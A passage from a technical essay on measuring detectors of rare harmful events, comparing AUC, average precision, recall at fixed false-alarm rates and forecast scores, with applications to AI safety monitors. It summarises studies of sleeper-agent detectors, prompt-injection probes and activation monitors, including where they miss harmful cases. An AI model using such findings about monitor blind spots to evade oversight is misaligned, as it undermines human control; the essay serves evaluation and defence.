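AUC can't separate these detectors at any base rate, while AP separates them more clearly the rarer the event.

Saito and Rehmsmeier then re-tested five programs that look for genes for microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. The test set came from a worm's genome and had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC (0.886), but MiRFinder had the largest precision-recall area (0.106, against RNAmicro's 0.054). RNAfold had an AUC of 0.706, which looks fairly good, but its precision-recall area was 0.015, less than twice the chance level of 0.008.

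Ecologists have a related reason to prefer AP. In *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) simulated species of varying rarity and found that enlarging the map affected AUC but not the precision-recall area. The extra land is mostly places where the species obviously can't live. Similarly, adding harmless cases that a monitor scores below every harmful one doesn't change the precision at any harmful case's rank, so AP stays the same. AP falls only if some of the added cases outscore harmful ones, as happens when a monitor's ordinary traffic grows. Sofaer and colleagues also warn that the precision-recall area is not an absolute index for comparing datasets.

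AUC can rise as an event gets rarer, if the event is rarer because its definition is stricter. Cook and Ramadas (2020), in *When to consult precision-recall curves*, modelled a score that has a correlation of 0.4 with an underlying risk. The AUC was 0.68 when the riskiest half of cases counted as positive and 0.80 when only the riskiest 0.5% did. They call this inflation, though the score does separate extreme cases better than average ones. A reader may take the higher AUC to mean that the alarms are more reliable, when most of them could be false.

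Recent papers still repeat the general claim. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, says that AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance because many false alarms may still amount to a low false-alarm rate. *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative.

### The answer of McDermott and colleagues

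McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that rarity by itself makes the precision-recall area a better measure for comparing models. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over harmful cases. For each harmful case, set the threshold at its score, and let F be the false-alarm rate and A the share of all cases flagged there. Then

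1 − AUC = the average of F,

1 − AP = the average of (1 − π)F / A.

The second line follows from the definition of precision. False alarms make up a share (1 − π)F of all cases, and dividing by A gives their share of the alarms, which is one minus precision. Both measures therefore penalize false alarms that score above harmful cases, but AP divides the penalty by the number of alarms, so a false alarm among 10 alarms counts a thousand times as much as one among 10,000.

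McDermott and colleagues conclude that the important difference between the measures is this weighting, not class imbalance. But the weighting itself depends on the base rate. In a half-harmful test set, a threshold with a recall of 10% flags at least 5% of cases, so AP multiplies the penalty there by at most 20. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it could multiply it by up to 100,000. Rarity therefore makes the two measures diverge, even if it doesn't settle which one is better. Siblini and colleagues found such divergence in practice when they ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets. On mostly balanced data, even the pair of measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets where under 1% of cases were positive, many pairs had low correlations.

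McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a harmless case ranked immediately above a harmful one. Swapping the two cases adds the same amount to AUC for any mistake, because it puts one more pair in the right order. According to their second theorem, correcting a higher-scoring mistake always adds more to AP than correcting a lower-scoring one.

Moving the first harmful case from rank 2 to rank 1 raises the precision at that case from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.5/n to AP. Moving the fifth harmful case from rank 5,001 to rank 5,000 raises the precision from 5/5,001 to 5/5,000, which adds about 0.0000002/n. The first move raises AP about 2.5 million times as much as the second, but both raise AUC by the same amount.

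However, the theorem is wrong as a strict rule. Moving the k-th harmful case from rank r to rank r − 1 adds k / (r(r − 1)n) to average precision, which depends on k as well as on the rank. If the first harmful case is at rank 10 and the tenth is at rank 20, moving the first up one rank adds 0.011/n and moving the tenth up one rank adds 0.026/n. The proof leaves out the fact that each move also reduces the number of alarms above the harmful case. The gain is roughly proportional to the precision at that rank divided by the rank, so mistakes near the top usually matter more, but a lower mistake can matter more if precision is higher there.

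### Groups with different base rates

The third theorem concerns two groups of people with different base rates. It assumes that scores are calibrated in the group with the lower base rate, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are harmful cases. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that adds most to AP almost certainly involves only people from the other group.

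This is because calibrated scores must average to the base rate. If one person in 1,000 in a group is a harmful case, at most one in 500 can score above 0.5. Almost no one in the group then ranks near the top, which counts most toward AP. The proof uses the second theorem and so has the same flaw, but the general tendency doesn't depend on the strict rule.

McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, they corrected 50 mistakes one at a time. Correcting the highest-scoring mistake each time, as a developer aiming for AP would under the second theorem, mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. Correcting mistakes at random, which suits AUC, improved both groups. In another experiment, they repeatedly shuffled nearby cases and kept the best of several shuffles. When they used AP to choose the best shuffle, the AUC of the 1%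 group fell. The results cover 20 simulated datasets, but the 1% group had only about two harmful cases among 200 people in the first experiment and about one among 100 in the second.

They also trained models on four real datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and hospital deaths, and split each by sex and by race. Across the eight comparisons, AP favoured the group with the higher base rate more strongly as the difference in base rates grew (a rank correlation of 0.905). The evidence was mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The groups' base rates ranged from 9% to 97%, so none of these outcomes was rare.

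For a monitor, the groups could be languages or types of harm. If requests for help with fraud are a hundred times as common as those for help with weapons, a developer who selects models by overall AP will mostly be selecting for how well they detect fraud requests. Calculating AP separately for each type of harm would avoid this.

### A claim with few sources

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for keywords to find out how the preference for precision-recall areas had spread. Of these, 8,244 mentioned both measures. The researchers screened those papers with language models, reviewed the results by hand, and added papers from a manual search. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of those, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

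The most common misattribution was to a paper that recommends looking at precision-recall curves when classes are imbalanced, but not comparing models by the area under them. An operator can read the precision at the recall they need from the curve, while the area averages precision over recalls they may never use.

### When to give the top more weight

McDermott and colleagues recommend AP when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example when choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory. They recommend AUC when misses are very harmful or when nobody knows how the model will be used.

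Their advice about costly misses needs a qualification when events are rare. In the running example, the lowest-cost threshold is near the left edge of the ROC curve even if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator using that threshold needs a good ordering at the top of the list, which AP measures better than AUC does. Rarity is thus a reason to prefer AP only when costs or a budget keep the number of alarms small.

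Cook and Ramadas compare two classifiers in an example from earlier work. The first has an AUC of 0.77 and a precision-recall area of 0.49. It ranks half the positive cases at the very top and some of the rest far down. The second has an AUC of 0.87 and a precision-recall area of 0.04. It ranks every positive case within roughly the top 500 of about 2,000. Someone who can check only 100 cases should choose the first, and someone who must find every positive case should choose the second.

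AP is useful when the evaluator knows that reviewers will start at the top of the ranking but doesn't know how many conversations they will read. If the evaluator knows that number, k, hits at k is better, because AP can put too much weight on the first few ranks. Suppose one monitor ranks 35 of the 100 harmful conversations first and the other 65 just below rank 10,000, while another ranks 100 harmless conversations first and then all 100 harmful ones. The first monitor has an AP of 0.35 and the second has an AP of 0.31. But a team that reads 200 conversations a day would find 35 harmful ones with the first monitor and all 100 with the second.

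AP also averages precision over every level of recall, including levels at which hardly any alarms are correct. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues that an operator who needs to limit the share of alarms that are false should instead measure the highest recall achievable within that limit. Unlike recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, this measure changes with the base rate.

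## Measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% wants to know what fraction of harmful cases a detector finds at that rate. This fraction, the recall, is the height of the ROC curve at 0.1% on the horizontal axis.

### Computing it

The evaluator sets the threshold so that the chosen share of harmless test scores lies above it, then computes recall as the share of harmful cases that score above the same threshold. With 10,000 harmless cases and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest harmless score. Papers often write the result as TPR@0.1%FPR.

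If tied scores leave no threshold at exactly the chosen false-alarm rate, the evaluator needs a rule for reporting recall. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Under this rule, a monitor with only yes-or-no output, a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a recall of 0 at 0.1%. Linear interpolation between the origin and the monitor's point on the ROC curve would give 0.08, but an operator could reach that recall only by ignoring alarms at random.

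*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which studies attacks on a surgical robot, points out that AUC can stay high even when a few harmless cases get very high scores, but those cases then determine the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an example in its tests of two purpose-built detectors of hidden instructions, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, and two general language models prompted to act as judges.

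| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.83 | 2.1% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.90 | 57.4% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.93 | 55.3% |

ProtectAI v2 and the Qwen judge differ by 0.08 in AUC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the Qwen judge's recall is more than a hundred times higher. Flagging 1% of cases at random would find 1% of the attacks, so ProtectAI v2 is no better than chance at this rate.

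An AUC very close to 1 does guarantee some recall. The average share of harmless cases that outscore a harmful one is 1 − AUC. Every harmful case that the detector misses at a false-alarm rate of F has at least a share F of the harmless cases above it, so the missed cases alone contribute at least (1 − R)F to that average. Hence

R ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / F.

An AUC of 0.998 guarantees a recall of 0.8 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it does not guarantee any recall at 0.1%. Guaranteeing a recall of 0.8 at 0.1% requires an AUC of 0.9998.

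### Partial AUC

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate describes a single threshold. Partial AUC covers a range of thresholds by taking the area under the ROC curve between a false-alarm rate of 0 and a cap, F₀. Dividing this area by F₀ gives the average recall over that range. This average is also the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a harmless case drawn at random from the highest-scoring fraction F₀ of harmless cases.

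The raw area is awkward to read because even a perfect detector only gets F₀. A common rescaling, which scikit-learn uses, gives random scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Random scores have a recall equal to F, so their area is F₀²/2, and the rescaled value is

½ × [1 + (partial AUC − F₀²/2) / (F₀ − F₀²/2)].

In the first section's example, monitor B had a higher AUC than monitor A, although A's recall was 0.8 and B's was 0.1 at false-alarm rates up to 0.1%. With a cap of 0.1%, the rescaled partial AUC is 0.90 for A and 0.55 for B, which ranks A first. But 0.55 makes B look almost useless, even though its recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is 100 times that of random flagging. The average recall over false-alarm rates up to the cap is easier to interpret.

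Partial AUC weights all false-alarm rates up to the cap F₀ equally, so 90% of its weight falls between F₀/10 and F₀. If the cap is 1% and the team can tolerate only 0.02%, just 2% of the weight falls on thresholds the team could use. Changing the cap can also reverse a comparison. Suppose monitor C has a recall of 0.4 at every false-alarm rate up to 1%, while monitor D has a recall of 0.2 up to a rate of 0.5% and 0.7 from there to 1%. C has the higher average recall with a cap of 0.5% (0.4 against 0.2), but D has the higher average with a cap of 1% (0.45 against 0.4).

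### ROC curves on logarithmic axes

On an ordinary ROC plot 10 cm wide, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so on an axis from one in a million to 1, rates up to 0.02% take up 38% of the width.

A logarithmic recall axis makes small recalls visible as well. The three detectors compared earlier, all with an AUC of 0.80, had recalls of 0.18, 0.03 and 0.004 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On linear axes, these points are crowded near the bottom-left corner. Logarithmic axes separate them clearly, because successive recalls differ by factors of about six and seven.

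Random scores still lie on the diagonal of such a plot, and lines of equal precision run parallel to it. At the running example's base rate, the 50% precision line is four powers of ten above the diagonal, so a reader can see whether a detector ever reaches it.

The plot's logarithmic vertical axis puts recalls of 0.5 and 1 closer together than 0.1 and 0.3, and it can't show a recall of zero. For detectors with high recall, it is better to make only the horizontal axis logarithmic. The left end of the plot is also less reliable than it looks. With 10,000 harmless test cases, the range of false-alarm rates from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as any other factor of ten but depends on about ten cases.

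### The argument from privacy research

Computer-security researchers have long designed detectors for low false-alarm rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that research on membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, should do the same. Most papers on these attacks had reported AUC or accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

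Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, but an attacker trying to extract training data loses little by missing a record and a lot by wrongly claiming one. Accuracy is also an average over all records, so it can be low even when an attack reliably exposes a few people and breaches their privacy. Carlini and colleagues preferred recall and false-alarm rate to precision because precision depends on the share of records that are members of the training set, which may be unknown.

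They illustrate the point with two imaginary attacks. A targeted attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. A diffuse attack is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Their overall accuracy is the same, since 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. If the targeted attack gives its highest scores to the members it is sure of, the recalls are as follows.

| False-alarm rate | Recall, targeted attack | Recall, diffuse attack |
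|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The targeted attack's recall is a hundred times higher at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, but only twice as high at 0.1% and hardly different at 1%. When a detector reliably finds a small group of harmful cases, recall reveals this only if the false-alarm rate is small compared with that group's share of all harmful cases.

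Real attacks showed similar differences. The simplest, by Yeom and colleagues, labels records as training data if the model's errors on them are small. On CIFAR-10 pictures, it was correct about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, which should be the most likely to come from the training data, it was correct only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the largest errors, which it labels as outside the training data, it was always correct. The attack was therefore good at identifying pictures that were not in the training data, but of little use for finding those that were.

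Carlini and colleagues then built LiRA, the strong attack that Pollock and colleagues later used to decide which pictures were vulnerable. LiRA trains many shadow models, half of them with a given record and half without. It converts each model's confidence p in the record's correct label to ln(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed, then fits one normal distribution to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. The record's score is the ratio of the two densities at the target model's value. If the two distributions are correct, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that a threshold on this ratio gives the highest possible recall at any fixed false-alarm rate.

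The next table compares LiRA with Yeom's, Watson's and Long's attacks on CIFAR-10. Watson's attack adjusts for each picture's difficulty by subtracting the average error on that picture from shadow models that weren't trained on it. Long's attack makes confident guesses only about unusual pictures.

| Attack | Accuracy | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
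| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Yeom's and Watson's attacks had almost the same accuracy, but only Watson's found an appreciable number of members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Long's had the lowest accuracy but the second-highest recall at that rate. Measuring recall at low false-alarm rates also changed which models looked most exposed. AUC rose with the gap between training and test accuracy. At low false-alarm rates, however, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than models trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models had a smaller gap.

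*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still described LiRA as widely considered the best membership inference attack at extremely low false-alarm rates.

### From privacy to monitors of AI

A researcher with a background in differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting individual records, proposed on the forum LessWrong that AI safety should also measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The proposal responded to an Anthropic post about detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. The detectors in that post had AUCs of about 97% to 99%, too close to show which was better. The post's plots zoomed in on false-alarm rates up to 5%, so readers could estimate recall at 1% but not at 0.1%.

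The proposal was that anyone presenting a detector of misaligned behaviour should report recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Someone with a new detector could then show that it improves on a published one. A favourable reply included the post's main plot redrawn on logarithmic axes and a table of recall at the three rates.

Later work on monitors shows that a detector with a high AUC can still miss many positives at a low false-alarm rate. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that its best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91, about the same as prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with about 55% for a prompted model with 70 billion parameters.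 The post concludes that the probes work better as a first filter than on their own.

### Comparing monitors with a model's own refusals

A monitor for harmful requests ought to catch more than the model already refuses. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this by treating refusal as a detector. Each model refuses some harmless requests, so refusal has a false-alarm rate. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then compared its recall with that of refusal.

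The study covered 15 open models and 38 ways of detecting harm from their internal activations. Its main test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked suspicious. The next table gives medians over the 15 models. Latent Guard is a published monitor that checks whether a model's activations are closer to those for typical harmful requests or typical harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 is a separately trained safety classifier.

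| Detector | AUC | Recall at the refusal's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | – | 0.32 |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The linear probe has a higher AUC than both versions of Latent Guard. But at the matched false-alarm rate, the version of Latent Guard applied just before the reply has considerably higher recall than the probe, whose recall only equals that of the model's own refusals. On requests similar to the training data, all the activation monitors had AUCs of at least 0.998, so AUC was no help in choosing between them there.

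Latent Guard's median gain over refusal within a model was 7 percentage points, and part of it came from refusals that the study's search for stock phrases missed. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Mishra and colleagues also found that activations just before the reply mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A monitor that reads these activations will therefore tend to miss the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

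The results also depend on which harmless requests set the threshold. The linear probe's recall is 47 percentage points higher than refusal's if only harmless requests with alarming words are used, but 8 points lower if only harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) are used. With the threshold from the alarming requests, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, while the models refused only 4% of those requests.

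The median false-alarm rate in this comparison was 4.5%. That is the right rate for testing whether a monitor improves on refusal, but it would mean 45,000 false alarms a day in the running example. We can infer little from these results about how the monitors would compare at 0.02%.

### A probe with an AUC of 0.998

Measuring recall at a low false-alarm rate doesn't help if the harmless test cases are too easy. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, while the model replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. They added a banner with malicious instructions to one screenshot in each task, and the probe had to pick out the steps with a banner. Its AUC was 0.998 on 20 held-out tasks, which had 20 steps with a banner and about 200 without.

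That AUC guarantees a recall of at least 0.8 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so measuring recall at that rate would also have made the probe look good. But none of the clean steps had a banner, so the probe might have been detecting banners rather than malicious instructions. Li and colleagues therefore put other banners on the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colours as the originals. Some contained gibberish, some contained an ordinary instruction, and some were blank coloured rectangles.

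The experiment did not show that the probe could distinguish malicious banners from gibberish ones, because the 95% interval for that AUC included 0.5. With only 20 banners of each kind, the interval was also too wide to rule out a moderate difference. For instructions hidden in text, a classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, had an AUC of 1.000. Adding the instructions always made the prompt longer, so length alone was enough to detect them. The probes had AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text attack.

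### Alarms that come too late

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate, after each step an AI agent takes, the risk that its task will fail. The monitor raises at most one alert per task, when the estimated risk first reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on separate successful tasks, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured recall on new tasks. Average recall ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across four benchmarks.

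With the same target rate, two simpler methods matched or exceeded PrefixGuard's recall on three of the benchmarks, catching 81% to 100% of failed tasks. But their alerts came just before the task ended. Huang and colleagues' measure of how early the first alert arrives averaged 0.03 to 0.12 for the simpler methods and 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard. An evaluator who needs time to intervene could count an alert as a hit only if it comes a set number of steps before the end.

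AUC also doesn't measure how early a detector gives warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests monitors for replies that degenerate into repetition. On one model, a probe with an AUC of 0.9986 covered 9% of the 256-token warning window, while another with an AUC of 0.9948 covered 46%. Both eventually detected every failure. On two of the models, the highest AUC came from a rule that flags only the last token of a reply that has reached its length limit.

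### Choosing the rate

If the operator has a false-alarm budget, the evaluator should use it as the fixed rate. Another reasonable choice is the rate of the system the detector would replace or supplement, as in Mishra and colleagues' comparison. Any other choice is fairly arbitrary, and recall can change a lot between nearby rates, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found for several families of jailbreak. An evaluator without a budget should therefore report recall at several rates and, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, the full curve on logarithmic axes.

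Papers choose very different false-alarm rates, which makes their results hard to compare. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on probes for sabotage and deception, uses 2%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), on moving probes from one model to another, uses 10%. Even at 10%, recall showed weaknesses that AUC understated. On one dataset, recall fell from 82% for a probe used on its own model to 55% for a transferred probe.

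| False-alarm rate | Used in | False alarms a day in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Carlini and colleagues | 10 |
| 0.1% | Carlini and colleagues; *WaveDetect* | 1,000 |
| 1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* | 10,000 |
| 2% | *Telling FIBS* | 20,000 |
| 5% | *Beyond AUROC* | 50,000 |
| 10% | Huang and colleagues; *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | 100,000 |

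Converting recall from one false-alarm rate to another requires knowing the shape of the ROC curve. A recall of 0.5 at a false-alarm rate of 5% implies a recall of 0.19 at 0.1% if the curve is a power law with γ = 0.25, but 0.07 if the scores are normal with equal variances. Reporting recall at a shared set of rates, like the three proposed on LessWrong, would remove most of the need to convert. Publishing the scores would remove it entirely, because readers could compute recall at whatever rate they need.

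A false-alarm rate also has to be stated with its unit, such as per decision or per hour. The surgical-robot monitor scores windows of 227 milliseconds and makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would produce about 16 false alarms an hour during surgery.

### Few harmless cases above the threshold

At a low false-alarm rate, the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. In a test set with 100 harmless cases, a 1% rate allows only one above the threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report recall at 1% for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases. Mishra and colleagues used a much higher rate, but their thresholds still depended on only about 24 flagged harmless requests per model.

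The resulting uncertainty can be large. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the Llama judge's recall is 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. The Qwen judge's interval is much narrower, from 52.5% to 62.7%. Presumably many attacks score close to the Llama judge's threshold, so a small shift in the threshold changes its recall a lot. These data aren't enough to tell which judge is better at this false-alarm rate.

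Evaluators can report how many harmless cases lie above the threshold. They can also resample both the harmless and harmful cases and reset the threshold each time, as Mishra and colleagues do, to get an interval for recall that includes the uncertainty in the threshold. If too few harmless cases lie above the threshold, recall at a higher false-alarm rate is more informative. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a protocol for auditing attacks on language models, allows recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate only when there are enough harmless cases to support it, and rules out extrapolation when there are not.

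### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Carlini and colleagues chose each attack's threshold from the same ROC curve they used to report its recall. This is acceptable for comparing attacks on one large dataset, but it makes a detector look better than it will be in use. Suppose an evaluator picks the lowest threshold that flags only one of 100 harmless test cases. The measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but on new cases of the same kind it will average about 2%, because the threshold sits at the second-highest harmless score. With 100 false alarms among 10,000 harmless cases, the same effect raises the rate only to about 1.01%.

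Picking a new threshold for every dataset causes a larger error, since a deployed monitor usually has one threshold for all its traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

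The evaluator should set the threshold on a separate calibration set and then keep it fixed, as *MechAudit-40* requires and Huang and colleagues did. The false-alarm rate on the test set will differ somewhat from the target, so the evaluator should report it alongside the recall. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold meant to give a rate of 10% gave 11.4%. A detector that exceeds the target rate gains some recall from its looser threshold, which makes it look better than a detector that stayed within the target.

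## Scoring a single threshold with one number

Some detectors output only yes or no, and others run at a fixed threshold. The evaluator then has one table of outcomes and often wants to reduce it to one number. Researchers have argued about how to do this since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996) tells the history and gives the combined results in *The Finley Affair*.

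| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No warning | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Warnings raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, and 72 of Finley's 100 were wrong. His 8-hour forecasts for May passed this test because eight of the ten warnings were correct. Their accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never warning.

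### Five scores for Finley's table

Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct rejections. His score is now called the critical success index (CSI) or threat score:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28 / 123 = 0.228.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also ignores correct rejections:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 56 / 151 = 0.371.

F1 equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), so the two always rank detectors the same way, and reporting both is unnecessary.

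The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share s of the forecasts and someone guessing at random makes the rest. If the guesser warns with probability g, recall is s + (1 − s)g and the false-alarm rate is (1 − s)g. Subtracting one from the other leaves s, so

Peirce score = recall − false-alarm rate = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

The Heidke score compares accuracy with the accuracy expected from the same number of warnings issued at random. A hundred random warnings would have given Finley an accuracy of 94.7% on average. His actual accuracy was 0.355 of the way from there to 100%, and that fraction is his Heidke score. M. H. Doolittle devised this score in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, but wrote that removing chance from such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

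The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between the forecast and the outcome, each coded as 0 or 1. It equals

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(product of the table's two row totals and two column totals),

which is 0.377 for Finley.

### The same forecaster with rarer tornadoes

The next table keeps Finley's recall and false-alarm rate and changes only how common tornadoes are.

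| Base rate | CSI | F1 | Heidke | MCC | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 55 (Finley) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.52 |

As events become rarer, false alarms dominate the denominators of CSI, F1 and the Heidke score, so all three eventually fall in proportion to the base rate. MCC falls more slowly because, for rare events, it is close to the square root of precision times recall. When the base rate falls by a factor of ten, MCC falls by a factor of about three.

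The Peirce score doesn't depend on the base rate. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, it approaches recall when events are rare. This happens only if the forecaster also warns rarely, which keeps the false-alarm rate small.

### How many false alarms a hit is worth

Each score implies how many extra false alarms are worth accepting for one more hit, and this determines which threshold gives the highest score. The denominator of CSI is false alarms plus all tornadoes. One more hit adds 1 to the numerator and each false alarm adds 1 to the denominator, so the score stays the same when each extra hit comes with 1 / CSI extra false alarms, or 4.4 for Finley. He could have raised his CSI by warning whenever the chance of a tornado exceeded 1 / (1 + 4.4), or 19%.

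The same calculation for the other scores gives these results at Finley's threshold.

| Score | False alarms worth accepting per extra hit | Lowest chance of a tornado that justifies a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 50% |
| Heidke | 4.3 | 19% |
| CSI and F1 | 4.4 | 19% |
| MCC | 5.9 | 14% |
| Peirce | 54 | 1.8% |

In the Peirce score, one hit always offsets as many false alarms as there are harmless cases per harmful one. An operator maximizes the score by flagging every case that is more likely than average to be harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one miss lowers the score as much as 9,999 false alarms.

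Under CSI, F1, Heidke and MCC, the number of extra false alarms that one extra hit offsets depends on how well the detector performs. At an F1 of 0.8, one extra hit offsets 1.5 extra false alarms, and at an F1 of 0.1 it offsets 19. Hand's objection to AUC, that it weights errors differently for different detectors, therefore applies to these scores too.

The next table compares the running example's original threshold with its stricter one (a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%).

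| Score | Original threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.016 | 0.33 |
| Heidke | 0.016 | 0.33 |
| MCC | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Peirce | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The strict threshold does much better on the first four scores, and the original one does better on the Peirce score. As the earlier comparison of misses and false alarms showed, the better choice depends on whether a miss is worse than about 490 false alarms, but none of the five scores includes the evaluator's judgement of how bad a miss is.

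### Net benefit

Net benefit does. If a miss is as bad as r false alarms, then

net benefit = (hits − false alarms / r) / number of cases.

For Finley's forecasts with r = 10, net benefit is (28 − 7.2) / 2,803 = 0.0074, equivalent to 7.4 hits per 1,000 forecasts with no false alarms. Never warning has a net benefit of 0, so net benefit is the reduction in expected cost compared with having no detector, in units of the cost of one miss.

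Net benefit is at most the base rate, so it is always small for rare events. If the operator would accept up to r false alarms to catch one harmful case, net benefit is negative when precision is below 1 / (1 + r), and the operator would do better to switch the detector off. The best threshold flags every case whose chance of being harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + r).

Multiplying net benefit by the running example's million conversations compares the two thresholds from earlier in hits a day. When r is 100, the original threshold has a net benefit of −20 hits a day and the strict one has 58. When r is 1,000, the values are 70 and 60.

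An evaluator who can't settle on one value of r can work out the range in which a detector is useful. Finley's warnings were better than no warnings if a missed tornado was worse than 72 / 28 = 2.6 false alarms. Always warning would have added 23 hits and 2,680 false alarms, so it would have been better than his forecasts only if a miss was worse than 117 false alarms. Between those limits, his forecasts were better than never warning or always warning.

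The upper limit divided by the lower one is 45, which is also the odds ratio, another common score for these tables. It means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a warning as after no warning. CAWCR's page wrongly explains it as odds of about 45 to 1 that a tornado warning would be a hit. Those odds were 28 to 72.

The idea behind net benefit is almost as old as Finley's table. Peirce's 1884 paper also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. In 1890, Nichols argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low for an ordinary forecast, because a tornado matters more.

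### Why scores vanish for extreme weather

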